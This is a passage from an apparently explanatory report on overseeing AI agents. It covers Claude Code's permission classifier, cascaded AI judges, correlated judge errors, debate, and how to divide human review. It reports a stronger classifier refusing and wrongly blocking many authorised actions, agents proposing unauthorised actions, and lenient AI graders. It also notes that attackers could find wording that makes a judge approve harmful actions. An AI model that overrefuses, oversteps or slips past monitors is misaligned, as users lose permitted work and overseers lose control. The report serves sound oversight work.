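Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. Such a large drop in both kinds of error is unusual for a single change, and suggests that missing information had caused most of them. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the rules stated, none proposed an unauthorised action.

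Those results are a best case, because the researchers took the rules from the test's answer key. Real users would forget some rules and get others wrong.

Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the new model refused to complete the second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

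### Using a person's attention

People added little in the August experiment because they were judging a single command, with little patience and no more information than the classifier had. In the ambiguous tasks, the user could have supplied information the classifier could not infer, such as which jobs were theirs. One question at the start of a task could prevent more errors than many approval requests during it. Yang and colleagues recommend asking when the limits are unclear, though they did not measure how often an agent would need to ask.

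People can also be good at catching overreach when they have little to read and much of it is wrong. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Some decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote rules in advance.

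Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, and the automated reviewer roughly 54%. That reviewer was not Claude Code's, and the gap is small enough to be chance. Still, 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, supervising was their whole task, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. A programmer who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day has much less reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

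It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for a few kinds of action where a mistake would be serious. Claude Code lets users require an approval prompt for particular commands, such as publishing code, while the classifier handles the rest. According to Vorwerck, an engineering manager at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

Rules like these help only if people then make a real decision. In Yan's experiment, the participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%. Each rule could always allow a type of action, never allow it, or make the assistant ask each time, and participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked.

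## AI judges that pass uncertain cases to stronger judges and to people

Claude Code brings in a person after several blocks in a row, even if the classifier was sure about all of them. A judge can instead decide only the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger model, and then to people. Researchers have mostly tested this on AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare written outputs. With enough human-labelled examples, a company can set the confidence level so that the judge's decisions agree with people's at a chosen rate. But the judge doesn't pass on the mistakes it is confident about, and the next judge would often make the same mistakes.

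### Estimating a judge's confidence

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) studied AI judges that read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The researchers counted a pick as correct if it matched the majority choice of people who had compared the same pair.

Two obvious measures of a model's confidence, the probability it gives its answer and the score it reports when asked, both greatly overestimated how often the judges agreed with people. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on 72% of pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, but the gap between its probabilities and its rate of agreement averaged about 22 percentage points.

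Jung and colleagues propose an alternative called Simulated Annotators. They show the judge five choices made by one human annotator and ask it to predict what that person would choose for a new pair. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. If the five predictions conflict, the average is low and they treat the judge as unsure. The method reduced the gap to 9.5 points.

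When the researchers gave the example pairs random labels, the gap still fell to about 11 points, so most of the improvement did not come from imitating real people. Varying the prompt and averaging the answers probably exposes verdicts that depend on small details of wording. A company with only one human label per case could therefore get most of the benefit.

Contradictions between a judge's own verdicts are another sign of uncertainty that is easy to check. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-70B score answers separately and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 23% of pairs, or 15% when the researchers used the full set of probabilities behind each score. A company could send the conflicting cases to a stronger judge or a person, but this would miss cases where the judge is consistently wrong.

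### Working out a threshold

Suppose a company wants its judge to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. It collects cases that people have already labelled and tries out a confidence threshold. The judge decides $n$ of the labelled cases at that threshold and disagrees with people on $k$ of them. If the true rate of disagreement were $\alpha = 10\%$, the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer disagreements would be

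$$P = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

The threshold passes if $P$ is at most $\delta$, the company's limit on the risk of a false assurance. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold, lower it step by step until one fails, and use the last one that passed. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the judge will disagree with people on at most a share $\alpha$ of the cases it decides.

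Here is an invented example with 500 labelled cases and $\delta = 10\%$.

| Confidence threshold | Cases decided | Disagreements | Chance of so few if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | About 6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | About 6% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | About 14% |

The company would set the threshold at 0.90, so the judge would decide 40% of cases and pass the rest on. At a threshold of 0.85, the judge agreed with people 92% of the time, which is above the target, but a judge whose true agreement rate was only 90% would do that well about one time in seven.

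This allowance for luck makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues also tried going without it, choosing the lowest threshold at which disagreement in the sample was below the limit. With GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, that method met the target in only about half of their trials.

The second judge needs its own threshold, set using only the labelled cases that the first judge declined, because those cases tend to be harder. The judges also have to share the risk $\delta$. With three judges, each gets about 3.3%, and none of the thresholds in the table would pass. The company would have to label more examples before it could let the first judge decide any cases.

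### Agreement and the share of cases decided

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade that started with Mistral-7B, a small model, and escalated to GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo. All three are far weaker than current models, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the choice of models. The researchers repeated each test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data, using about 400 or 500 labelled examples and a $\delta$ of 10%.

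| Dataset | Target agreement | Cases the cascade decided | Trials that met the target | Decisions made by GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of online posts) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena (real conversations) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J (a benchmark for AI judges) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every case, it missed the target in every trial on all three datasets. The cascade met the target in just over 90% of trials, as the proof predicts. The cascade was also cheaper. With a target of 80% on Chatbot Arena, a simpler version cost about a fifth as much as GPT-4-turbo alone and decided 78% of cases, and a version without GPT-4-turbo cost about an eighth as much and decided 68%.

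The drawback is that the cascade can leave many cases undecided. Jung and colleagues introduce their method with the problem of judging a million pairs of answers. At the rate for TL;DR, the cascade would leave about 443,000 of them undecided, far too many for most companies to give to people. Such a company would have to accept a lower target, find better judges or leave many cases unreviewed.

The cases the cascade declines are also harder for people. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on the cases the cascade decided, but only 82% did on those it declined. If a company sends a declined case to one person, that person will give a minority answer nearly one time in five. The company may need several reviewers for these cases, or clearer instructions about what counts as a better answer.

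### Limits of the guarantee

The proof assumes that live and labelled cases can be treated as random draws from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and then judging answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of trials. However, all the conversations came from the same source, and nobody was trying to deceive the judge. An attacker could search for wording that makes a judge confidently approve a harmful action, and the labelled examples would contain nothing like it. The company would also need new labels after changing the judge's prompt or giving its agents new tools.

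Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average rate of agreement. If one decided case in ten involves financial records and the judge agrees with people on only half of those, it can still reach 90% overall by agreeing on about 94% of the rest.

When harms are rare, the company should apply the same test to a set of actions known to be harmful, with $\alpha$ as the highest miss rate it will accept, rather than target overall agreement. In the first section's example, one action in 1,000 was harmful, so a judge that confidently approved everything would miss every harmful action but still agree with a careful reviewer 99.9% of the time.

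Also, the guarantee is for agreement with people, who may be wrong. The testers in Anthropic's August experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands. A company that used such approvals as labels could end up with a judge guaranteed to repeat most of the testers' mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds even when two models make the same mistake, because the human labels reveal the mistake and the threshold allows for it. But up to 10% of the decided cases may be wrong, and no later judge sees them. The danger is greater when a company uses no human labels and treats agreement between several models as a sign that they are right.

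*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

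Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models should agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. But Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of accurate models shared more wrong answers than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A company that picks a second judge by its brand may therefore get one that makes nearly the same mistakes as the first.

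Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. The grades understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the judge had answered the question incorrectly.

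Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers compare the agreement they observe, $c_{obs}$, with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{exp}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

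Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement, $c_{exp}$, is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options.

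Nine AI judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

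These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody has found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found, like Kim and colleagues, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

### Nine judges and about two votes

An overseer can usually only allow or block, so two overseers that are both wrong about a case give the same wrong answer. The important measure is therefore how often they are wrong about the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people.

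The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information. With $k$ judges and an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6, independent votes. Human annotators were more independent, and Kohli estimates that panels of them would be worth between four and six votes on the same kinds of task.

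If the correlation were Kohli's 0.39 instead of the 0.3 assumed in the first section, the system in which either layer can block an action would let through about 31 harmful actions a day instead of 25. Judging sentences is a very different task from spotting dangerous commands, so a company would have to measure the correlation for its own overseers.

Kohli's results also show that a company could correct up to 90% of the panel's errors by sending every disagreement among the nine judges to people, but people would have to read two-thirds of the cases. The judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was wrong on about 251 of those. All nine gave the same answer on the other 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, so these errors would remain. If the judges had been independent, almost none of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Many of the items were ambiguous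 by design, so people would have fewer disagreements to read on easier work.

### Choosing a second judge

The most accurate second judge available may not be the best at catching the first judge's mistakes. Suppose the first judge misses 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. One candidate for second judge misses 8% of harmful actions, and its misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the first judge's. Another misses only 4%, but with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula in the first section, the less accurate candidate would miss about 24 of the 100 actions and the more accurate one about 33. A company can find out which candidate catches more of these mistakes by testing each one on actions that the first judge is known to have missed.

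Mixing model families helps only slightly. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More complicated ways of combining the votes barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to weight the judges.

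Giving the judges new evidence looks more promising. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on factual claims, some of which had been made false by changing a number or a name. Without sources to consult, all three models accepted the same false claim about 3 times as often as independent judges would have when a number was wrong, and about 18 times as often when a name was wrong. When the models were given a trusted reference, they never all accepted the same false claim.

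Looking up a reference for every claim takes time, so Zhou and Lin first use labelled examples to measure how often the judges share mistakes. If shared mistakes are common, the system checks every claim the panel accepts against a reference, even when the judges are unanimous. If they are rare, it skips the references. In a control test with few shared mistakes, this avoided lookups for about 28% of claims and raised the share of false claims accepted by only 0.4 percentage points. The method has no formal guarantee, and the labels go out of date as the claims change.

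The references were also correct by design. When a simple search program chose them instead, the judges still accepted fewer false claims but rejected more true ones. Even so, the result fits the experiment in which adding missing rules to a request sharply reduced the errors of Claude Code's classifier.

### An AI examiner at a Polish appeal board

A small study of legal writing found that giving an AI judge a reference doesn't always help. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam requires candidates to draft a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three AI models took the 2025 written test. The official examiners and GPT-4o both marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

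| Model that wrote the judgment | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

All three models failed when the examiners marked their work and passed easily when GPT-4o did. The gap was widest for the use of legal provisions, where GPT-4o gave each model 28 out of 30 points and the examiners gave each zero, partly because some judgments cited provisions that do not exist. Their marks for language were much closer. The examiners said GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic until read carefully.

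The company could not fix such marks by subtracting a fixed number of points, because GPT-4o's marks differed by only five points when the examiners' differed by 29. No one would have escalated because of GPT-4o's marks either, since all three were comfortably above the pass mark. Comparing them with even a few human marks would have revealed the problem.

With only three judgments and one AI examiner, the study is too small to show how lenient AI judges are in general, or whether a second AI examiner would have been lenient about the same faults. The human examiners may also have been harsher if they knew that AI systems had written the judgments. But GPT-4o was not simply favouring OpenAI's own model, since it overrated the Polish model the most. It also had access to the correct analysis, unlike the judges in Zhou and Lin's first test. Checking one number against a reference is probably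 much easier for a model than finding where a long legal argument goes wrong.

### Does an AI advocate help?

In a court appeal, the losing side files a brief to show the judges where to look for a mistake. A company could similarly have an AI advocate point out possible mistakes to its second judge. But the advocate might argue just as well against a correct decision. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from Claude Code's classifier for this reason.

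The evidence that advocates help a judge is strongest when they know something the judge does not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, and they could quote it to the judge. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Part of the gain must have come simply from the judges seeing quotations from the story.

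In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. Debate did better than a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer.

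Both experiments are from 2024 and used much weaker models than today's, but they suggest a way to design an appeal. Like the losing party in Shavell's theory, a user may know something useful, such as that a folder contains only temporary files. An AI advocate that reads the same log as the second judge may have nothing to add, so it would be more useful if it could look up the folder's contents and quote them. Since a single adviser did worse than two opponents, the company should also have another model answer the advocate's argument.

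An AI judge may be able to ignore some irrelevant pleas. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the conviction. Sympathy swayed the human judges but not GPT-4o, which followed the precedent. But every version included briefs from both sides, so the experiment can't show whether the briefs improved GPT-4o's decisions. A false claim about the evidence may also be harder to resist than an appeal to sympathy.

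A company could test an advocate by having the second judge review the same decisions with and without its arguments. The test must include correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 first decisions are wrong. Without an advocate, the second judge corrects 50 of them and wrongly reverses 2% of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 68 errors. With an advocate, the second judge corrects 70 but wrongly reverses 7% of the correct ones, which leaves 93 errors. If the company had tested the advocate only on wrong decisions, it would have seen the 20 additional corrections and missed the 45 additional wrong reversals.

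## Dividing a fixed amount of human review among appeals, samples and drift checks

The agents at the company in the first section take 1,000,000 actions a day. Its two AI layers block 1,854 of these actions, 999 of them by mistake. They allow the other 998,146, of which 145 are harmful. Suppose the company employs ten people who can each judge 100 actions a day carefully. It then has 1,000 human reviews a day, or one for every thousand actions.

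Users appeal 300 of the blocks on a typical day. If reviewers read only blocked actions, nobody would look for the 145 misses. Nobody would notice either if the reviewers grew careless, as people tend to over a long session. One workable plan is:

| Use | Reviews a day | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 300 | Release actions that the AI layers wrongly blocked |
| Random sample of blocks nobody appealed | 100 | Estimate how many are wrong and find recurring causes |
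| Riskiest 2% of allowed actions | 400 | Find misses |
| Other allowed actions | 100 | Notice new kinds of harm |
| Seeded items | 50 | Test reviewers against known answers |
| Blind second reviews | 50 | Measure how well reviewers agree |

Appeals correct the most mistakes per review. If 180 of the 300 appeals succeed, reviewers release 0.6 wrongly blocked actions per review, while they find about one miss per 172 reviews of the riskiest 2% of allowed actions. Checking allowed actions is a better use of their time only if finding a miss is worth about 100 times as much as correcting a wrong block. It may well be, because one miss can lead engineers to a fault that causes many others.

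The sample of unappealed blocks covers people who gave up instead of appealing. After 180 successful appeals, 819 of the 1,554 unappealed blocks (53%) are still wrong. With a hundred reviews a day, reviewers can estimate that share to within about ten percentage points after one day and two after a month.

### Finding a miss at all

If a share $p$ of allowed actions are harmful, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the company needs

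$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With 145 misses among 998,146 actions, $n$ is about 20,600 checks. At 500 checks a day, the company would need about 41 days to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one miss.

A risk score greatly reduces the number of checks needed to find a miss. Suppose a model ranks the allowed actions by how likely they are to be harmful, and the riskiest 2% contain 80% of the misses. That group has 116 misses among 19,963 actions, so about 515 checks are enough. The company's second layer already serves as a crude risk score, since about 600 checks of the actions it released would give the same chance of finding a miss.

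The other 29 misses are scattered among 978,183 actions, about one in 34,000. They still matter because a risk score trained on misses people have already found may give a new kind of attack a low score. If people read only high-scoring actions, they will find more attacks of the kinds they already know, engineers will retrain the score on those, and the new kind will stay hidden.

A hundred checks a day outside the risky group would find one of those 29 misses about once a year. Their main purpose is to detect much worse failures. If a new fault made 1% of ordinary actions harmful, the checks would have a 95% chance of finding an example within three days. Even after 3,000 checks without a miss, though, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or nearly 1,000 misses a day.

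### Weighting what reviewers find

The company can't pool the two samples without weighting them, because it reviews one in 50 risky actions and one in about 9,800 ordinary actions. Each miss that reviewers find should count as $1/\pi$ misses, where $\pi$ is the chance that the company selected that action for review.

Suppose that in 30 days reviewers find 70 misses in the risky group and none elsewhere. Each represents about 50 misses, so the estimate is 116 misses a day. If they also find one miss elsewhere, it represents about 9,800, and the estimate rises to 442 a day. Without weights, 71 misses in 15,000 reviews would give an estimate of about 4,700 a day, more than ten times the weighted estimate.

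The jump from 116 to 442 also shows that a single rare find is weak evidence about the total. The company should report the two groups separately, and respond to a miss in the ordinary group by reading more actions like it. It also has to record each action's chance of selection when it draws the sample. Actions that people review because of a complaint have no known chance of selection, so they don't belong in the estimate.

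### Neyman's rule

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for dividing a sample between groups in 1934. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ items and the results within it have a standard deviation of $S_h$, the most precise estimate of the total comes from giving that group

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

of the $n$ reviews. Large groups get more reviews, and so do groups whose items differ most. For a yes-or-no question, $S_h=\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

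Here the rule gives the risky group only 111 of the 500 checks, because the ordinary group is 49 times as large. This split works well for estimating the number of misses but poorly for finding them. The table compares four ways of dividing the 500 checks. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in one day's estimate.

| Checks in the riskiest 2% and elsewhere | Misses found a day | Standard error |
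|---|---|---|
| 10 and 490 (simple random sample) | 0.07 | 538 |
| 111 and 389 (Neyman's rule) | 0.66 | 306 |
| 400 and 100 (the plan) | 2.3 | 538 |
| 500 and 0 | 2.9 | No estimate for the other 98% |

The plan finds about 30 times as many misses as a simple random sample and estimates the total equally well. No split gives a useful estimate for a single day, because the standard error is too large relative to the true figure of 145. Averaging over 90 days reduces the standard error to about 57 under the plan and 32 under Neyman's rule.

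Neyman's rule also requires the miss rates in advance. A company that has never found a miss among its ordinary actions might enter a rate of zero, and the rule would then assign no reviews to them. Setting a minimum number of reviews for every group prevents this.

### How many human reviews an AI judge can replace

A company can learn more from a fixed number of human reviews if an AI judge rates all $N$ items and people rate a random sample of $n$. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human ratings this two-stage design needs. The company uses the difference between the human ratings and the judge's ratings of the sampled items to correct the judge's average, much as federal rechecks correct the states' food assistance error rates. Because the company sets each item's chance of selection, an inaccurate judge makes the estimate less precise but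 doesn't bias it.

Let $n^*$ be the number of human reviews the company would need without a judge, and $\rho$ the correlation between people's ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's. Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}$$

The table applies it to an estimate that would otherwise need 200 human reviews.

| Correlation | $\rho^2$ | Judge rates 400 items | Judge rates 2,000 | Judge rates any number |
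|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.84 | 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

The last column, $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, is the minimum number of items people must rate, however many the judge rates. A moderately good judge still helps. If a judge with a $\rho^2$ of 0.5 reread all 1,554 unappealed blocks, the plan's 100 human reviews of those blocks would be as informative as about 190 without the judge.

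For rare harms, the saving is close to zero. The company's first overseer catches 95% of harmful actions, but about 95% of its flags are wrong, so the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is only about 0.2. With $\rho^2$ at 0.04, using those verdicts could save the company at most 4% of the human reviews. Such a model is more useful for choosing what people review. With the risk score and Neyman's rule, the company needs only a third as many checks as a simple random sample would need for the same precision.

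Kim also considers judges that are better at some kinds of rating than others. In one example, the judge rates 500 items of each of two kinds, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The most efficient design has people rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, which agrees with Neyman's rule. Reviewing an equal share of each would take about 101 reviews instead of 94, so the best split saves little. Kim found savings of up to 12.9% when the judge's quality was very uneven, and barely 2% when it was moderately uneven. A badly chosen split needs many more reviews. For example, 150 reviews of the first kind and 45 of the second would give the same precision as 33 and 61.

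The company has to estimate $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the company will review too little. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The method also treats human ratings as correct, so the company has to test its reviewers separately.

### When more screening saves time

Another way to make limited human review go further is to have an AI judge filter the work first. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a workflow in which AI workers produce drafts and a person must approve each one. A judge can screen the drafts first, and any draft that the judge or a person rejects goes back to a worker.

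In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, 30% of drafts are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the good drafts and passes 20% of the bad ones. If the unit of time is an hour, the workers can produce 100 drafts an hour, the judge can screen 90 and each person can read 10. The table shows how many drafts people approve per hour under Lin and Zhang's formulas.

| Human reviewers | No screening | As much screening as possible | Best policy |
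|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 46 | 46, by screening every draft |
| 8 | 56 | 64 | 65, by screening about 65% of drafts |
| 10 | 70 | 64 | 70, by screening none |

The same judge, with the same accuracy, can help or do harm depending on how many people review drafts. Five people can read 50 drafts an hour, and screening raises the share of those that are good from 70% to 91%, so the judge saves them time. Ten people can read everything the workers produce, so the judge saves no time that anyone needs, and each good draft it rejects takes up a worker's time again.

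When tasks differ, the bottleneck can also determine which ones should get priority for screening. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge with a lenient one. The strict judge's approvals are correct 95% of the time, but 28% of its rejections are mistakes. The lenient judge's approvals are correct 85% of the time, and 16% of its rejections are mistakes. Tasks with the strict judge should get priority when human reviewers are the bottleneck, but tasks with the lenient judge should get it when workers are, because they cause less needless rework.

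The model assumes that human reviewers never err, and it counts approved drafts rather than harm, so it can't be used to determine how much screening is safe. But wrong blocks create rework in the company's system too, because agents try again and users appeal. If the company let either of its AI layers block an action alone, misses would fall from 145 a day to 5, but blocks would rise to about 70,000. At the current appeal rate, users would file about 11,300 appeals a day, and the reviewers could read fewer than a tenth of them.

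Even a small daily excess of appeals builds up. If appeals rise from 300 to 400 a day and the reviewers still read 300, 3,000 people will be waiting after a month. In one of Lin and Zhang's simulations, queues grew without limit under all three policies that accepted new work whenever there was room, including one that sent the ideal share of drafts to the judge.

A manager with a backlog of appeals will want to move reviewers off samples, because users complain about slow appeals but not about unread samples. The company should therefore set aside reviews for samples and drift checks in advance. When appeals exceed their share of reviews, an AI judge could decide those where its confidence is above a threshold set from human labels, and leave the rest to people.

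### Testing reviewers with known answers

Exam boards have long checked people who judge the same kind of thing all day. Most boards in England that mark on screen use seeded items, according to *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) by Ofqual, the exam regulator. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers, agree on the right mark for each and decide how far an examiner may differ from it. Examiners then mark these answers without knowing which they are. Seeded items typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, according to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016). The plan uses the same share, with 50 seeded items in 1,000 reviews.

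To check reviewers for drift, the company could seed their work with past actions on which a panel of experts has agreed. It needs harmless actions as well as harmful ones, because a reviewer can drift towards flagging too much. Harmful actions are much rarer in real work than among the seeds, so reviewers who expect seeds may be more alert than usual. That improves their reviews, but if they learn to recognise the seeds, the results will make them look more accurate than they are.

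When a reviewer fails a test, the company should also recheck what that reviewer has decided since last passing one. At the Welsh exam board WJEC, an examiner whom the board has stopped must discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark more test items before resuming, according to its *Marking quality assurance process*. The board then decides whether to keep the examiner's earlier marks, adjust them or have someone mark the papers again.

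Research on exams shows that drift occurs but that its total effect varies. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' strictness and consistency changed over time, so it was difficult to predict from one year how someone would mark the next.

By contrast, Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports little overall effect. Mathematics marking stayed fairly stable, markers of short English answers became slightly stricter, and essay marking became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. These shifts changed students' results by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in that result, but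 the two findings are compatible because individual changes can cancel out in an average. Even when the average is stable, a user whose appeal goes to an unusually strict reviewer is still affected.

Stable marking can also be inaccurate. Dickens reports in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* that seeded items showed nearly half of pupils did not get the "definitive" grade on one English literature paper. The causes were inconsistent marking and the design of the tests. Some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, since two good examiners can value an essay differently.

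### Second reviews and agreement by chance

In a blind second review, another person judges the same action without seeing the first verdict. The simplest measure is how often the two verdicts agree, but this can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. If 90% of outputs were correct, a judge with exactly those rates would be right 89% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything, which would be right 90% of the time.

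Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, corrects for this. It uses the formula Goel and colleagues used to compare AI models, except that the expected agreement is what two reviewers would reach if each gave the same number of each verdict as they actually did, but at random. $\kappa$ is about 0.25 for the judge that catches a quarter of wrong outputs, where the expected agreement is 85%, and 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

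The company should take most of its 50 second reviews from blocked actions, where reviewers' verdicts split about evenly. Nearly all randomly chosen allowed actions are harmless, so agreement on them is poor evidence of careful review, because two reviewers who approved everything without looking would also agree every time. The company should recheck some verdicts of each kind, since rechecking only one kind can bias the result, as it did in the food assistance programme.

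Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so it can change when the mix of actions changes, even if the reviewers apply the same standards as before. It also stays high if two reviewers become lenient together, which the seeded items are meant to detect.

### A chart that adds up small changes

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects a small change that persists. If reviewers normally get 10% of the seeded items wrong, the company expects about five wrong answers a day out of 50. Each day it adds the number of wrong answers, $x_t$, to a running total and subtracts an allowance $k$, without letting the total fall below zero:

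$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

The allowance should be a little above the normal figure, so that the total falls on ordinary days. Here $k$ is 6, and the company investigates when the total exceeds 5.

| Day | Wrong answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 (alarm) |

No single day looks very unusual, since even nine wrong answers would occur by chance on about one day in 17. But four bad days in a row are harder to explain by chance, and the chart adds them up.

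With these settings and no real change, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 56 days. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change. The company should keep separate charts for harmful items that reviewers pass and harmless items they flag, because the remedies differ. It could also keep a chart for each reviewer, but at five seeded items a day, those charts would take weeks to detect anything but a large change.

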